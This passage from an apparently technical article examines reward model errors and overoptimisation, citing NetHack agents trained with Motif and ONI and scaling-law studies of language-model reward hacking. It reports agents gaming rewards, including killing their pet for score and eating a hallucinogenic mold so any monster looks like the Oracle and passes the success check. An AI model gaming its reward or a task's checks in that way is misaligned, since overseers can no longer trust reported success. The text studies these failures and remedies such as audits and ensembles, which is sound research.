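The mistake about items is the most harmful because it is systematic. The episodic count correction doesn't help much, because it limits the reward from each caption but not the number of captions that earn a reward. The lookup table gives 20 undeserved rewards and the reward model gives 200. At about 1.2 points per caption in a game, an agent could collect at most about 24 points from the lookup table's errors and about 240 from the reward model's.

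Motif provides a real version of the kitten problem. A NetHack character starts with a pet, and killing it raises the game score because the kill earns points and the pet can no longer take kills from the player. Klissarov and colleagues found that agents trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained on Motif's intrinsic reward did so 33.4% of the time, although this figure varied a lot (±25 percentage points). The reward model evidently didn't reward killing the pet in the same way as killing any other monster.

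### Overoptimisation

A few undeserved rewards would do little harm if the agent came across them at random, but training makes them more common. Eventually the agent's real performance may fall while its score from the reward model keeps rising. This is called overoptimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on language models that answer written instructions. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90% of the results. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and checked with the gold model whether the answers had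 improved.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from those it gave before training. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. At about 2.7 times that distance, the whole improvement is gone. A reward model with a smaller $\beta$ lets training go further before performance falls.

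More labels improved gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. ONI's classifier seems to have worked with 2,000 to 3,000 labels, but deciding whether a short game message is helpful is much easier than comparing two long answers.

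Random errors alone don't explain why performance falls. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score. An answer that scores 10 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 8 points better than average, so higher proxy scores still mean better answers on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to inputs unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. An exact-match table can't fail in this way, although an agent can still exploit the limited number of wrong labels in it.

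Training a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure real performance and found that the same formula fits such methods well.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score a proxy could achieve before overoptimisation set in grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. In its simplest form, the formula implies that going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the best achievable improvement by only 12%.

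The trend held when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of those is likely to be about $\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ standard deviations above average. A label on one answer gives no information about similar ones, so the theory describes a lookup table more closely than a network. It is a little surprising that the same curve fits networks that do generalise. Perhaps generalisation raises the curve without changing its shape much.

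The theory also implies that the policy can safely move about 2.3 units of KL divergence further from its starting point for every tenfold increase in labels. Such a tight limit suits a chatbot, which can already write reasonable answers before reinforcement learning starts. A NetHack agent starts out knowing nothing, so it couldn't learn to play well if it had to stay close to its initial policy. Aouad and colleagues tested their formula by selecting and reweighting sampled answers, and left tests with policy training to later work.

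### When the agent outgrows its labels

A reward model can become less accurate even if the agent isn't exploiting it, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns (policy drift). An agent that gets better at NetHack reaches deeper levels and sees messages that were rare or absent when the labels were collected. Suppose a reward model is wrong about 2% of messages on the early levels and 30% on deeper ones. If 5% of the agent's messages come from deeper levels, the overall error rate is 3.4%. If half of them do, it is 16%, although the model hasn't changed.

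Motif's agents performed well even though its reward model stays fixed while they train, which should make it vulnerable to drift. Klissarov and colleagues report that these agents sometimes scored twice as high as the agents whose games supplied the labelled messages. Agents trained only on Motif's intrinsic reward even scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. A fixed reward model can evidently train an agent well beyond the skill of the players whose games it learned from, at least in the early game, where many of the same messages keep appearing.

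ONI's classifier keeps learning during the run, but it did no better than Motif on the four main tasks, so the comparison provides no clear evidence that updating helps. The two systems also use different kinds of labels and different collections of messages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of updating. A better test would run ONI twice and freeze the classifier partway through one of the runs, but Zheng and colleagues don't report one.

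The best direct evidence is Ye and Benton's retraining test with stories, in which the updated reward models did better than the first one. This is the right kind of comparison, but it covered only one task and very few runs.

Gao and colleagues also calculated what updating might achieve. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

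$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

Four rounds would give 2.4 times the improvement at the distance where a single reward model reaches its peak. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first, which probably means collecting four times as many labels in total. By the formula of Aouad and colleagues, training one fixed reward model on 40,000 labels instead of 10,000 would add only about 7%. If both formulas held for the same system, spreading the labels over the run would be far better than collecting them all at the start. But the factor of 2.4 is a calculation that Gao and colleagues did not test, and they expect it to break down when there are too many rounds.

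### Faults that neither method can fix

Some failures have nothing to do with how the system stores or extends its labels. The clearest example is the hallucination trick that Motif's agents used on the Oracle task. Agents trained with both the task's reward and Motif's intrinsic reward succeeded in about 30% of games. Klissarov and colleagues watched them play and found that the agents almost never left the first level.

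Instead, the agent waited, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse. Hallucination keeps changing how monsters look, so the agent stood next to one without attacking it until it looked like the Oracle. The success check only tests whether the Oracle's symbol is next to the agent, so the task was marked complete.

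Neither reward produced this behaviour alone. With only the intrinsic reward, agents played cautiously, killing monsters and staying alive longer. With only the task's reward, they learned nothing useful. Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where two rewards each lead to acceptable behaviour separately but to unwanted behaviour when added together. The intrinsic reward taught the agent to survive and fight, and the task's reward encouraged it to use those skills for the trick.

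The reward weights strongly favoured the trick. Success counted for 500 points, as in ONI, while Motif multiplied the intrinsic reward by 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a 30% chance of success was worth as much as 1,500 points of unscaled intrinsic reward. Because of the count correction, few agents could collect that much from helpful messages in one game.

Better labels would not have prevented this, because it is reasonable to label killing a monster as helpful. A lookup table with the same judgements would have encouraged the same skills. The fault was in the success check, which can be fixed without any labels. When Klissarov and colleagues changed the task so that success didn't count during hallucination, Motif's agents still found the Oracle, though less often.

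Rewording the prompt slightly, while keeping the judgement much the same, also removed the trick. Agents trained on the new labels went down into the dungeon to look for the Oracle. This remedy requires new labels for all 500,000 pairs, and it is unreliable because there was no obvious way to predict which wording would work. The two prompts gave similar results on the Score task, so a test on that task alone would not have revealed the difference.

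Another fault comes from the labeller. Klissarov and colleagues found that their language model tended to prefer longer messages, and warned that this may have made the reward worse, though they didn't measure the effect. In NetHack, a long message often means that several things happened at once, which isn't necessarily progress. A lookup table would repeat this bias only for the messages it holds, but a reward model could extend it to other messages by learning that length itself is good, since length is an easy pattern to pick up.

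Work on chatbots suggests that this problem is hard to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that when models were trained directly on preferences, smaller models relied more heavily on response length. Adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Remedies and their cost in labels

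The most direct remedy for undeserved rewards is to label the inputs that receive them. The system could move captions to the front of the queue if the reward model currently rewards them but the language model hasn't labelled them yet. In the invented example, 60 of the kill messages qualify, and ONI's language model could label them in about five seconds. The new label on the kitten would help only if it overrode the reward model's prediction, so the system should use the stored label whenever there is one. This requires no extra labels, but it also brings back the wrong reward for the newt.

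Long written answers require many more fresh labels. Ye and Benton needed roughly 50,000 to get the full improvement in stories. They labelled samples of the current policy's answers, not just those with the highest rewards, so their results don't show how many fewer labels they would have needed if they had labelled only the highest-reward answers.

An ensemble of reward models needs more computing time but no extra labels. If each additional network slowed ONI as much as the first, five of them would cut its speed from 26,000 steps a second to about 17,000, and a full run would take about 33 hours instead of 21. Aouad and colleagues include ensembles among the methods that can reduce overoptimisation. The title of a paper they cite, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), states the main limitation, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Networks trained on the same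 labels tend to make the same mistakes. Five networks might give the kitten different rewards, but all five would learn to reward the useless items.

An ensemble can also withhold rewards when its networks disagree. For example, if five networks give a caption probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.4, 0.85 and 0.9, the average is 0.8, which would normally earn a reward. A cautious system would use the lowest value, 0.4, and give no reward. This also needs no labels, but it misses deserved rewards, as the lookup table does, especially for new discoveries, where the networks are most likely to disagree.

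Some theory supports this kind of caution. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic estimate succeeds, provided the labels cover the right inputs. In NetHack, the closest thing to a test is Motif's cutoff, though it withholds the reward from messages with low scores rather than uncertain ones. Klissarov and colleagues found that performance on the Score task hardly depended on where they set the cutoff, so agents can apparently do without many of the smaller rewards.

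Finally, researchers can audit the reward model by comparing its predictions with labels that they keep out of training. To estimate an error rate $e$ to within a margin $w$ with 95% confidence, they need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, e\,(1-e)}{w^2}$$

labels. For an error rate of about 5% and a margin of one percentage point, that is roughly 1,800, which ONI's language model could produce in under three minutes. Repeating the audit every hour would use about 4.5% of the labels in a full run. Motif's held-out pairs could not detect drift, because they came from the same recordings as the training data.

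The audit sample should come from captions that the current agent has recently been rewarded for, since undeserved rewards for those captions harm its training. An audit doesn't improve the agent by itself, but it can show when to collect new labels or stop training. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out data are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size.

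An audit by the same language model can't reveal that model's own biases, such as a preference for long messages, so a person or a stronger model has to check some of the labels. If 300 randomly chosen rewards all turn out to be deserved, the true error rate is probably below 1%. At the speed estimated for Llama 2 70B, 300 checks would take about 13 minutes on one GPU.
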